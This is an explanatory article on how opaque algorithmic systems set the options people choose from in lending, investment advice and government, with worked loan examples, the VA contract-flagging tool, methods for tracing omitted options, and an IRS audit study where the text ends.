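# Opaque algorithmic choice menus in finance and government

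## How automated systems come to set the options people choose from

An algorithmic choice menu is a set of options that software has produced or narrowed down for a person, the chooser, to pick from. Examples include the loans a borrower compares on a website, the portfolio an online adviser proposes to a saver, and the next step a caseworker's screen suggests on a file. The menu also includes the order of the options, their labels and any pre-ticked boxes. The menu-setter is whoever, or whatever, determines what is on the menu. This is often several parties at once, since a lender may write the eligibility rules, a software firm may build the ranking, and a manager may limit the screen to three options. A menu is opaque when a person who needs to know why it looks as it does cannot find out.

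In a June 2020 conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's Digital Minister, the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagined the extreme case (transcript in Barmé 2020). An algorithm warns a prime minister that a huge financial crisis is coming and says what the government must do. It adds that it cannot explain why, because a human brain cannot analyse all the data behind the advice. Harari said such things are "increasingly happening", but he gave no real example before moving to a second hypothetical, in which the Chinese Communist Party lets software appoint its junior officials.

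Harari had raised the theme at the World Economic Forum five months earlier. In *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), he imagined people asking why they were refused a loan, or why the central bank left interest rates unchanged, and being told only that the computer says no. He called his scenarios possibilities, not prophecies. He also guessed that perhaps one percent of people understood the financial system and that in a couple of decades nobody would. By August 2026 his estimate was a decade, according to a line from *The Economist* that the economist Markus Brunnermeier put on a slide, but neither figure is a measurement.

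The software gives the prime minister in the scene neither a reason for its proposal nor an alternative to it, and these are separate problems. Even if it explained its one recommendation perfectly, it would still have determined what she could consider. If it instead offered six options without explaining them, she would have some choice but no way to tell whether a seventh would have been better.

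### Choice architecture, and where menus go beyond it

Behavioural economists named this kind of influence well before software took over much of it. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2014) observes that features of the environment in which people decide can sway them, whether or not they notice those features, and calls the person who creates that environment a choice architect. The standard example, retold in *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019), is a cafeteria where diners more readily take the food at eye level, so whoever stocks the shelves influences what they eat without banning any dish.

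*The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) describes a traditional choice architect as someone who decides which option to favour but cannot add or remove options. Algorithmic menus often have no such restriction. Facebook's News Feed picked around 300 of some 1,500 posts a day, on 2015 figures, but Mills and Sætra still count it as choice architecture because users can always go to a page directly and see what has changed there.

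That argument is weaker for loans, because people know who their friends are, but borrowers do not know which lenders a comparison site omits. An omitted lender may be effectively unavailable to a borrower even though she could legally borrow from it.

Some menus prevent people from choosing anything that is not listed. Harari gave Tang the example of a government form that offers "male" and "female". On paper, an applicant can tick both boxes, which Tang claimed to do often. On a screen, a programmer may have built the form so that it does not continue until the applicant ticks exactly one. Tang compared such code to a law of physics, since it determines what is possible for most people. Harari supposed that the programmer might be a 22-year-old in California who gave the matter little thought. Some people who set menus do not realize that they are doing so.

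Susser then asks what would happen if the cafeteria were different for every person who walked in. Websites routinely do this, using data about the visitor to adjust both the options and their framing. This matters to anyone who has to account for a menu, because two borrowers cannot assume that they saw the same offers, and an inspector who opens the site to check may see yet another set.

### The five stages that produce a menu

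Most menus are produced by narrowing a larger set of options in stages. Engineers who build recommendation systems, the software that picks videos, products or offers for a user, divide this process in slightly different ways. Google's course for developers lists three steps: candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. *Recommendation Systems • Introduction*, a set of technical notes, includes a four-step version from the chip maker Nvidia that makes filtering a separate step. Accounting for a menu requires dividing the process into five stages, because different people may control each one and an option can disappear at any of the first four.

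An automated system starts with a *candidate set*, which is all the options it considers before it removes or ranks any. An option left out of this set cannot appear later, however good it is. A comparison site, for instance, may include only products from firms that have a contract with it. Very large systems need a model to assemble the set. On YouTube, according to Google, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, from which a later model selects about ten to show. If the first step reduces a billion videos to a thousand, it keeps one in a million, while the ranking keeps one in a hundred. Even a complete explanation of the ranking would therefore not show why most videos were excluded.

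Next, a *filter* removes candidates before ranking. It may be a rule (no loans to people with less than two years in their job) or a model that predicts, say, fraud. Each candidate either passes or fails, so one that fails cannot make up for it with a low price or any other merit. Filters are set in a settings file or a contract and tend to be dull, so people who investigate a menu often overlook them and examine the more interesting ranking model.

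The system ranks the remaining options by a number called the *score*. Its designers decide what the score measures, and Google's *Scoring* warns developers that this decision directly shapes what users get. A system working as designed will favour click-bait if it scores videos by the chance of a click, and very long videos if it scores them by viewing time.

The *cut-off* determines which ranked options appear on the menu. It may be a count (show three) or a threshold (show everything that scores above 0.7). Either way, people don't see the options below it, even if one scored almost as high as the last option shown.

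The last stage is *presentation*, which covers the options' order, labels and wording, and which one the system selects in advance. Studies reviewed by Mills and Sætra found that defaults alone can shift what people choose. Presentation also affects later scores. People click the top option partly because of its position, so a model that learns from clicks will overrate options that were shown near the top. Google suggests correcting for this by scoring every candidate as though it were in first place.

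In symbols, the menu M that a chooser *u* sees is

M(u) = the *k* highest-scoring options *x* in C for which f(x, u) = 1, ranked by s(x, u),

where C is the candidate set, *f* the filter (1 for pass, 0 for fail), *s* the score and *k* the cut-off. Presentation then decides how M looks on the screen. The chooser's own decision enters only after all of this.

A hypothetical loan site shows how much one term in a ranking formula can change the options a borrower sees. Its database holds 60 loans, and a filter removes the 46 for which the borrower does not qualify. The site ranks the other 14 by expected commission, which is the commission on each loan multiplied by the estimated chance that this borrower will take it, and displays the top three. The four cheapest loans are listed below, and the other ten cost more and score lower.

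| Loan | Annual interest rate | Commission to the site | Chance she takes it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | $60 | 30% | 18 |
| B | 9% | $150 | 20% | 30 |
| C | 10% | $200 | 14% | 28 |
| D | 11% | $260 | 10% | 26 |

She sees B, C and D and takes B, the cheapest of the three. Its interest rate is two percentage points higher than A's, which comes to $200 on $10,000 outstanding for a full year. Every statement on the page is true, she qualifies for all three loans, and she chose freely and well among them. Had the site ranked loans by interest rate, she would have seen A, B and C. Had it shown four loans, she would have seen A under either ranking, at the bottom of the page in the site's order and at the top in order of interest rate.

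### Options selected, computed and written

The loan site picks from a list that exists before the borrower arrives. Mills and Sætra treat this as the basic form of all choice architecture, in which the architect selects the known possibility that best serves a fixed objective. In principle, an investigator can print such a list, rerun the filtering and see which step removed each item.

Other systems compute their options. An optimiser is a program that searches for the values that make some quantity as large or as small as possible while respecting certain limits. A textbook portfolio optimiser looks for the shares *w* of a saver's money to put in each asset so as to maximise

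expected return − λ × risk,

subject to the shares adding up to one, none of them being negative, and any further limits its designers impose, such as at least 10% in cash. The number λ says how heavily risk counts against a portfolio. Nobody ever writes down the candidate set here. It consists of every combination that satisfies the limits, and there are infinitely many. The limits do the work of the filter and the formula does the work of the score.

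An optimiser of this kind normally returns one answer, which is what the prime minister gets in Harari's scene. Designers who want to offer a menu typically run the program at several values of λ and label the results "cautious", "balanced" and "bold". The saver can switch among the three portfolios, but she cannot avoid the 10% in cash, because that limit applied in every run. Nor can she learn from comparing them that a portfolio without the limit was possible. If cash earns 1% a year and the rest of her money earns 6%, the limit costs her half a percentage point a year whichever portfolio she picks.

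Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write the options themselves. They produce text by repeatedly predicting a plausible next fragment of a word. If an official asks a model for four ways to shorten a hospital waiting list, it will write four because the request set that number. It does not choose them from an existing list, so no one can retrieve the rejected options. The training data, the developer's instructions and the official's phrasing together act as the filter, and a second run may produce a different four. An option may also be impossible, for example because it relies on a power the hospital does not have, a fault that is rare in a well-kept list of real products.

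Many products will mix these methods. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argues that AI-powered "choice engines" could help consumers overcome poor information and their own biases while preserving their autonomy. Such an engine could plausibly draw on a product database, compute what a household can afford and have a language model write up the result. The consumer would see the language model's text, but the database and the calculation would have done more to determine her options.

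### Three menus in use

In lending, Credit Karma shows its members credit cards and loans that it picks using their credit and income data. In a 2022 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had labelled offers "pre-approved" when they were not, and that for many of those offers almost a third of applicants were refused. The label was part of how the offers were presented, but it also made a claim about how they had been filtered. It implied that members had already passed the lender's eligibility check, which was still to come. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million.

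The cash limit has a real counterpart in investment advice. Schwab's automated adviser assigned clients portfolios based on their answers about goals and risk, and the portfolios included some cash. Schwab told clients that a disciplined method of portfolio construction determined the amount of cash. In a 2022 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Schwab's own analyses had shown the cash would leave clients worse off under most market conditions, and that an affiliated bank earned money by lending the cash out. Three Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

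In the government example, the people choosing are officials. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends to caseworkers what to do next about a migrant's case. *The Guardian* reported in November 2024, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials must write an explanation to reject a recommendation but need only click to accept one. The Home Office responded that a person reviews every recommendation. Even if so, the menu makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it.

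### Three sources of opacity

None of these cases depended on an algorithm too complex for people to understand. Schwab could have described its cash allocation in two sentences. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works. Firms and agencies may keep it secret to protect a trade advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The material may be open, but the person looking at it may lack the training to read code or statistics. Or the model may combine so many variables, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even specialists with full access cannot follow it.

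Each cause of opacity needs a different remedy, and the wrong one achieves very little. Where the cause is secrecy, the law can require disclosure or let an auditor inspect the system in confidence. Publishing a loan site's source code would do almost nothing for a borrower who cannot program and needs someone to explain it. Similarly, an agency that buys such systems needs staff who can understand what the vendor provides, but training won't help them if the contract denies them access to the ranking rules. When even specialists cannot understand the model, disclosure and training are not enough. The remaining options are to use a simpler model or to study the system from outside by changing the inputs and recording how the menu changes.

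The algorithm Harari describes is opaque because it is complex, and this kind of opacity seems the most unavoidable. A menu-setter who wants to withhold information also has a reason to claim complexity, so the claim is worth checking at each stage. A typical funnel uses the complex model to score the candidates and sometimes to assemble them. The filter may be ten lines of ordinary rules, and the cut-off is a number. A bank that cannot explain why its model gave one loan 0.71 and another 0.69 can still disclose that it considered only its own products, excluded anyone under 21 and showed three options.

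In a 2024 interview with Bruce Edwards for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Harari suggested that AI could invent financial devices that no human being can understand, let alone regulate. People choosing among such devices would not understand their options, even if every option were perfectly documented. This is a forecast, and he gave no example of such a device.

### Why a menu is harder to account for than a decision

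Because "accountability" can mean almost anything praiseworthy, the political scientist Mark Bovens gives it a specific definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose any but still get people redress.

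On this definition, an institution can be transparent without being accountable. A bank that posts its ranking criteria on its website has published material that a forum could later use to question it, but it has not yet had to answer anyone's questions.

The scheme fits a single decision well. If a loan officer turns down an application and the applicant complains to an ombudsman, the ombudsman can ask the bank for its reasons, and the bank can answer because it made the decision. When one actor sets a menu and another chooses from it, the conduct is divided between them. A chooser who picked B over C can explain that choice but not why A was missing, because she did not remove it and may never have heard of it. The menu-setter might be able to explain the omission, but often does not answer to any forum that could ask.

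Suppose that Harari's prime minister follows the software's advice, the economy collapses anyway, and parliament summons her. Most of what Bovens requires for accountability is in place, including an actor, a forum, an obligation to appear, questions, a judgement, and very likely a resignation. But she cannot explain the decision beyond reporting that the software recommended it, which does not justify it. The firm that built the software doesn't have to answer to parliament unless a law or contract requires it. Mills and Sætra hold that humans remain responsible however autonomous the system is. That rules out blaming the software, but several people were involved, each at a different stage. This gap in explanation can arise simply because whoever set the menu doesn't disclose how they did it. It would widen under what Brunnermeier calls "asymmetric understanding", his worry that AI systems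 will grasp how people think while people cannot follow the systems.

Menus also generate fewer complaints than decisions do. Someone the bank refuses knows about the refusal, but the borrower who took loan B is not aware of any grievance, and forums such as courts and ombudsmen mostly wait for someone to complain. If she did complain, the bank could correctly point out that each of the three loans was lawful, accurately described and open to her, and that she chose one herself. Any fault would lie in the selection of loans offered, and examining each loan separately would not reveal it.

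Algorithmic menus can also leave less evidence than refusal letters. A borrower can keep a letter, but a menu assembled for one visitor from that day's products and that day's version of the model disappears when the page closes. An ombudsman who asks a year later what the borrower saw can find out only if someone stored the menu.

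## Tracing how a set of options was produced

Tracing a menu means working out how each stage of the system narrowed the options for one person on one occasion. Vendors and manuals usually describe only how the system works in general. Such descriptions leave out that day's interest rates, the version of the model in use and any recent changes to limits, any of which can add a loan to the menu or remove it.

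The lender and figures in this example are invented. A customer asks for a loan at a branch, and an adviser reads her three offers from a screen. The lender has 12 loan products. Eligibility rules remove five of them, and a filter that predicts the risk of default removes three more. The system ranks the remaining four by the chance that she accepts multiplied by the lender's profit, much as the earlier loan site did, and displays the top three.

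| Loan | Chance she accepts | Profit to the lender | Score | On the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | $900 | 270 | Yes |
| B | 0.25 | $800 | 200 | Yes |
| C | 0.40 | $450 | 180 | Yes |
| D | 0.50 | $300 | 150 | No |

Loan D would have cost her the least of the four. A year later she finds it on the lender's website and asks why the adviser never mentioned it.

### Working back from the screen

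The investigator begins with what the customer saw, because the result of every later step will be compared with it. The best record is a stored copy of the screen with a date and time, but a printout or the adviser's notes may be enough. Without any of these, the investigator can still work out what the system should have displayed, but cannot check whether it did.

The next task is to list the stages and count the options entering and leaving each one. Here the counts should be 12, 7, 4, and 3. If the rules removed 5 loans but the risk filter received only 6, an unmentioned step removed one more. Someone might have manually blocked a product that a manager planned to withdraw, or the software might have skipped a loan because the pricing service took too long to respond. Documentation tends to omit such steps because nobody thought of them as decisions.

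Each stage also needs an owner, who can be identified as the person able to change it without asking anyone else. This is often not the person named in the design document.

| Stage | Options in and out | Who can change it | What to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product list | 12 | Product team | Products and prices on that day |
| Eligibility rules | 12 to 7 | Compliance department | The rules then in force, the customer's application |
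| Default-risk filter | 7 to 4 | Vendor (model), risk team (threshold) | Model version, threshold, credit data as received |
| Score | 4 ranked | Vendor (chance of acceptance), product team (profit and formula) | Model version, profit figures, formula |
| Cut-off | 4 to 3 | Branch software manager | The number of loans to show |
| Presentation | 3 | Branch software manager | Order, labels, any pre-selected loan |

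Two of the stages each have two owners, and an investigator can easily stop after finding one. If she asks the vendor about the risk filter, she will hear about the model but may never learn that the lender's risk team had lowered the threshold from a 10% chance of default to 8%. That change could have removed a loan from the menu without any change to the model.

The investigator then recovers everything in the last column as it stood when the menu appeared. A common mistake is to use the customer's current credit file. If the customer has paid off a credit card since then, the current file will produce a lower default risk, and loans that the filter removed last year may pass. The investigator needs the file that the system received, including any score that an outside credit bureau returned that day.

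She then uses these to replay the run on a copy of the system that is disconnected from the live one, so that the test does not trigger a new credit check or send the customer an offer. She saves the output of every stage and compares it with any surviving records of the original run. If any stages differ, she starts with the earliest one that does, because it may have caused the later differences.

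A replay can produce the same three loans as the original menu even when it uses the wrong data. Suppose the investigator can find only today's profit figures, and D now earns the lender $350 instead of $300. D's score is then 175, still below C's 180, so the replay shows A, B and C. If D now earns $380, it scores 190 and replaces C, and the investigator would wrongly tell the customer that the system had offered her loan D. Comparing the scores as well as the menus would reveal both errors, if someone kept the original scores.

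### Who can explain which part

The adviser knows what was on the screen and what the customer said about it. He does not know that a fourth loan was ranked, and if the screen is headed "best matches" he may honestly tell her that these were the best loans for her. The vendor's engineers can explain how their model estimates a 0.50 chance of acceptance for D, but they may not know that the lender multiplies this number by profit. The product team chose to rank by expected profit and can defend that choice, but it probably never looked at this customer's file and may not know that the branch software shows only three loans.

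A customer who asked each of them in turn could get several true answers and still not learn why she never saw D, the cheapest loan. The vendor built a model to predict acceptance, the product team wanted profitable loans, and someone in charge of the branch software wanted a tidy screen. No one person made all three choices, but together they excluded D without anyone having to decide to hide it.

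To close this gap, the lender needs someone whose job is to maintain the stage list, the counts and the names of the owners for the whole chain, and who has the authority to demand records from the vendor. More expertise within each team would not close it. This person need not understand the inside of every model, but does need to know that the acceptance model's output goes into a profit formula, and who to call about the model and the formula.

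### What the lender has to log beforehand

For a trace to work a year later, the lender's log would need to hold, for each menu:

- an identifier, the date and time, and the customer's data exactly as the system received it
- the full list of candidates, with the price and terms of each at that moment
- for every option removed, which rule or filter removed it, and the value that failed (a predicted default risk of 9%, say, against a limit of 8%)
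- for every option scored, the score and the numbers that went into it
- the version of the code, of each model and of the settings file
- the final screen, including order, labels and pre-selected options, and what the customer picked

If a language model wrote any of the options, the log must also include the complete prompt (the instructions and any accompanying documents), the exact model version, the settings that control randomness, and the raw output. Saving only the official's question is not enough, because developers usually put longer instructions before it that the official never sees.

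For 12 loans this comes to perhaps a page of data per customer, which costs almost nothing to keep. A video site with billions of candidates can't record why it passed over each one, but it can keep the version of the model that assembled the shortlist and log the shortlist in full. Privacy is the stronger objection to logging, because the log is a detailed file on someone's finances. That is a reason to restrict access and set a deletion date, though that date has to come after the customer's last chance to complain.

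With a good log, most questions do not require a replay. The entry for loan D would read "score 150, rank 4, limit 3", and the adviser could look it up while the customer waits. The replay then serves as a check that the recorded versions and data produce the recorded menu.

Organisations that skip this step cannot easily fix the problem later. A 2026 investigation by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) examined the AI chat tools the department had given clinical staff. According to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, the department could not identify which records staff had created with AI, so it could not search them for safety problems.

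### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The workings of one menu at the same department became unusually public. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia wrote a program to pick out VA contracts that the government could cancel, which it labelled "MUNCHABLE". He was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. He had started the job the day before he wrote the program and had no background in health care or government. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts from a source and reported on them in June 2025. By then Lavingia had posted a version of the code online himself.

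An outsider can therefore trace much of this menu. The candidates were contracts that Lavingia downloaded to his laptop. He put VA's total at 90,000 contracts and the department put it at 76,000, but neither figure is a count of the files he ran. In a companion analysis of the prompts, ProPublica describes two passes over each file, both limited to its first 10,000 characters. In the first, an older OpenAI language model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, the model labeled the contract munchable or not and generated a reason. Under the prompt's instructions, it was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and flag, among others, services that VA staff could do themselves. The prompt did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits".

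Lavingia then passed the list to VA employees. "I basically put munchable at the top and then the others below," he said. By his account, the program hid nothing, unlike the hypothetical lender's system. Any influence it had on the officials came from the label, the written reason and the order of the list.

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged part of the department's own procurement system, as well as internet service for VA offices, with the stated reason that the service was "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. Another flagged contract paid to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients and which were described in the contract as critical safety devices. The model filled in every field for that contract as "not found" and flagged it anyway, with the stated reason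 that there was no evidence of clinical support. A language model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its output.

These errors began at different stages, so no single repair would fix them all. Some values were wrong because the program had an outdated copy of the contract, and a better model would have extracted the same figure from it. The correct values were already in public databases. The internet contracts failed on an undefined criterion. With the ceiling lifts, missing information in effect counted against the contract, which an instruction to set incomplete files aside for a person would have prevented. Counting repeated values would have caught the identical $34 million figures, since 1,100 contracts are very unlikely to have the same price.

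ProPublica also noticed that the only clarifications added to the prompt in response to earlier mistakes concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Nobody seems to have added a correction for contracts it flagged wrongly, at least in that version.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values, that no contract ended without human review, and that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and also told ProPublica that decisions followed multilevel reviews by career experts, senior leaders and contracting officials. But many people inside the department told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision on a given contract.

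VA's prompt is public, but the route from the flagged list to the cancellations is not, so the trace cannot continue past the list. This differs from the invented lender, where the screen is easy to see and everything behind it is obscure. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had cancelled, but this overlap does not establish that the flags caused the cancellations. VA said at the time that it had ended nearly 600 contracts. If it had picked those at random from its 76,000, about 16 would have been on a list of 2,000. The comparison is rough because the cancellations were certainly not random and ProPublica's count is a minimum.

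Dates can also rule out a suspected source. The Spokesman-Review reported that DOGE staff had picked out more than 870 VA contracts by February 2025, focusing particularly on those categorized as "consulting" and "research". On March 5, VA (2025) announced that it was cancelling 585. Lavingia wrote his AI program about two weeks later, so it cannot have produced either list. Blaming the program for all of VA's cancellations would misidentify how a large share of those contracts were chosen.

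Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate in a June 13 letter posted on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee website (2025). They asked the questions about the tool that a trace should answer, namely what instructions Lavingia had received, who approved the code, and what had become of each contract he identified.

The inspector general's review came out in September 2026. According to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026), it covered 2,210 contract actions, of which VA had terminated 435 permanently and 100 temporarily. The review found that contracting officials generally complied with federal purchasing rules, and that in February 2025, before the tool existed, officials had under 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions. VA responded that its "methodical and careful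 review process" had prevented any harm to care. The article mentions algorithms only as one of the senators' original concerns and reports no finding about Lavingia's program, so the senators' questions about it remain open.

The review did find that VA had trouble recording even the outcomes. In May 2025 the department had sent Congress a list of 446 terminated contract actions, 78 of which it had never terminated. The list valued one contract at more than $21 billion, although it was worth about $74 million. A VA official attributed the wrong values to a dashboard that the department used to track terminations. The AI tool had made very similar errors, so an investigator who relied on the resemblance would have wrongly blamed the tool.

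### Where traces break down

Vendors often refuse to disclose how a model works, and a buyer has little leverage after signing if the contract didn't settle the matter. Even without access to the model, the lender can redo the multiplication, the ranking and the cut-off itself if it logged the 0.50 chance of acceptance returned for loan D. It can also ask the vendor what would have raised that estimate to 0.60, the level at which D would have tied with C. A vendor that won't hand over its model may agree to keep old versions and rerun one while an inspector watches, and a buyer can write that duty into the contract before signing.

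The people who hold the records may also stop responding or leave. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, could not reconstruct how DOGE had arrived at its claimed $1.76 billion in savings on a military health contract that nobody had terminated. DOGE did not respond to its requests for meetings or documents, according to Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT contract* (2026). FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* (2026) reports that DOGE officially ended on July 4, 2026. Investigators may have only a limited time to interview whoever set the menu, but a log kept by the agency that used the menu would not have depended on DOGE's cooperation.

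Overwriting destroys evidence, even by accident. A lender may retrain its model every night and save the new one over the old, or keep a product database that stores only current prices. Companies that rent out language models retire old versions, which customers may then be unable to run. Prompts are especially easy to lose because people edit them like any other text. When ProPublica asked Lavingia about a numbered part of his prompt that began at 2, he could only guess, within months of writing it, that he had disagreed with an earlier first item and deleted it. He thought the section probably dated from a session in which a colleague found the results not aggressive enough. Standard version control software, which records each change to a file with its date and author, would have let him check, provided that he had saved each version there and noted which one produced the list.

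The reason for a threshold may be lost even when the number survives. The lender's investigator can find the 8% limit in a settings file and still not know whether the risk team derived it from losses or copied it from an older product. Some thresholds do not look like decisions, such as the 10,000-character limit in the VA tool. That limit determined which facts about a contract could count, and it puzzled the experts ProPublica consulted because other OpenAI models accept inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia explained that he had to use an older model for which VA already had a contract, a reason that could have been recorded in a one-line comment beside the number.

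A replay may produce a different menu even when every version and setting is intact. Language models normally pick each fragment of text partly at random, so their output varies from run to run. Developers can turn the randomness down, and some systems let them store the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. This helps but does not guarantee identical text, because small differences in how a provider's computers do the arithmetic can change which fragment is picked when two are almost equally likely. Some recommendation systems also insert a random item to learn whether people like it.

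Even a small amount of randomness matters on a long list. If a model flags 2,000 contracts and a second run flags only 95% of them again, about 100 will drop off the list and some new ones will probably be added. Someone whose contract was among the 100 could fairly say that it was on the original list by chance.

For systems like these, the stored output is the only proof of what the chooser saw, but an investigator can use replays to estimate how typical that output was. The investigator runs the same prompt many times and counts how often each option appears. If an option from the original menu appears in 90 of 100 runs, the prompt and the model reliably produce it. If it appears in only 5, the official received an unusual menu, and a colleague who entered the same prompt would probably have seen different options. An option that never appears in 100 runs may still be possible, but its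 chance on any one run is probably below about 3%.

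## Finding the options that were left out

The customer in the loan example could ask about loan D only because she came across it by accident. To object to a missing option, a person must know that it exists, that she qualified for it and that it suited her better, and the screen shows none of this.

Most explanation tools do not help her, because they start from an output. Feature attribution, for example, divides a score among the inputs that produced it, so it could show why loan A scored 270. Running it on the three displayed loans produces three explanations, none of which covers loan D.

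The evidence is also most limited for missing options. A lender learns from what customers do with the loans it shows them. If the branches never show D, no branch customer accepts or refuses it, and the 0.50 chance of acceptance in the log is an estimate that nobody there has tested.

Four methods can recover some of the options left out. All four require access to the system or its logs, so in practice someone else has to use them for the customer.

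### Asking "why not?" at each stage

The simplest method is to follow one missing option through the funnel. The earlier trace of loan D is an example: D passed every filter but lost to C at the cut-off. The result is a contrastive explanation, which explains why one option was chosen rather than another.

Investigators should report every stage that would have excluded an option, not just the first. Suppose that another of the lender's products, loan E, requires two years in the same job and the customer had worked in hers for 18 months. If the report gives only that reason, she will probably conclude that she would have seen E six months later. She would be wrong if E would then have failed the risk filter. To check, the investigator should carry E through the later stages as though she had met the job requirement.

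Someone also has to identify an omitted option before anyone can check it. If the lender has 12 products, it can check all nine that were missing from the screen and keep those that were cheaper than something shown. But this misses any loan that was never on the lender's product list, such as a better one from a nearby credit union. To find those loans, the investigator needs a list from another source, perhaps a regulator's register or a rival comparison site.

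### The smallest change that would have admitted it

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. Here the output is D's presence on the screen. D had to beat C's score of 180, and the customer's estimated chance of accepting D was 0.50, so its profit had to exceed 180 / 0.50 = $360. Several other changes would have done as well, each on its own:

| What changes | Actual value | Value that puts D on the screen |
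|---|---|---|
| Profit on D | $300 | Above $360 |
| Her chance of accepting D | 0.50 | Above 0.60 |
| Profit on C | $450 | Below $375 |
| Her chance of accepting C | 0.40 | Below 0.33 |
| Loans on the screen | 3 | 4 |
| What the score measures | Expected profit | Cost to the borrower |

The customer controls almost nothing in this table. If the risk filter had removed D, she might have paid off a credit card and tried again. But it didn't, so the table is mainly useful for working out which stage's owner to ask.

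The profit row has an odd consequence. If the lender had earned the extra money by charging her a little over $60 more, D would have reached the screen because it was a worse deal for her. (If the higher price had cut her chance of accepting to 0.45, the profit would have had to pass $400.)

The method's weak point is how it defines the "smallest" change. $60 of profit and one more line on a screen have no natural common scale, so whoever runs the search has to decide how to compare them and can steer the answer through that choice. A lender would rather tell a customer that loan D fell just short in the ranking than that a manager allows only three loans on the screen. It is safer to report the smallest change that each person who controls a stage could make. With a complicated model, the search can also return impossible changes, such as making the applicant younger.

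### Constraints that rule an option out together

An optimiser has no list of rejected options to search, so explaining why an option is missing means finding the limits that conflict with it. Suppose an online adviser offers a saver three portfolios and she asks why none of them has 70% in shares. The designers require at least 10% in cash and at least 25% in bonds, and allow at most 80% in shares and 5% in property. The limit on shares permits 70%, and so would either minimum alone, but the cash and bond minimums together take up 35%, which leaves at most 65% for shares.

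Software can find such conflicts. It adds the saver's wish as an extra constraint, "shares equal 70%", and confirms that no portfolio satisfies all the constraints. Then it removes the designers' constraints one at a time, restoring each one only if the problem becomes solvable without it. Every constraint left at the end is necessary to the conflict, and operations researchers call the result an irreducible infeasible set.

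A large problem may contain several of these sets, and the order of removal determines which one the software finds. That set may not be the smallest, which can take far longer to find. Relaxing one limit may also only expose another conflict. The method doesn't show why a limit exists, either. For Schwab's portfolios, it might have identified a cash minimum but not the affiliated bank that profited from the cash.

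Many missing options break no constraint. A screen showing A, B and D would have been permissible, but replacing C with D, the customer's cheapest loan, would have lowered the screen's total under the lender's own scoring from 650 to 620.

### Rerunning the system with another objective

Those 30 points depend on what the score measures. An investigator can replace the score, rerun the ranking and compare the menus:

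| Rank the four loans by | Menu | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance × profit (in use) | A, B, C | D |
| Profit alone | A, B, C | D |
| Chance of acceptance alone | D, C, A | B |
| Cost to the borrower | D first, then two others | A, B or C |

The profit figures kept D off the screen. The vendor's model rated D as the loan she was most likely to accept, so the heading "best matches" is hard to defend.

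Almost any option would have been favoured by some objective, so the investigator should choose the alternative objective, and explain the choice, before looking at the results. Options that a filter removed will stay missing unless someone reruns the filter too. The largest difficulty is usually getting data about the options that the system passed over. The cost of loan D is on a price list, but nobody knows what an audit would have found in an unaudited tax return.

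### What a different target did to US tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, worked around this problem for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The options here are tax returns, and the menu is the list of returns that the IRS audits. Hardly anyone chooses from this menu. One program picked about three-quarters of the audited returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers, and no human examiner reviewed its selections.

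The team included IRS and Treasury economists and first circulated its results in January 2023. It had data on about 148 million returns for 2014, about 780,000 ordinary audits, and nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers whom the IRS had picked at random between 2010 and 2014. The random audits made the rerun possible because they uncovered errors on returns that the selection software would not have selected.

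The IRS does not record race, and its audit software did not use race as an input. Elzayn and colleagues estimated each filer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and one likely to overstate it. They checked this reasoning against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. On the lower estimate, the rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. Among EITC claimants, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4, and a gap remained between claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

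The IRS keeps its selection models confidential, but it has said publicly that its main EITC program looks for overclaimed refundable credits, meaning payments to people who do not qualify for them. Elzayn and colleagues then built one model to predict those overclaims and another to predict underreported tax from any source, and used each to select 1.45% of EITC returns.

| Basis of selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per selected return |
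|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

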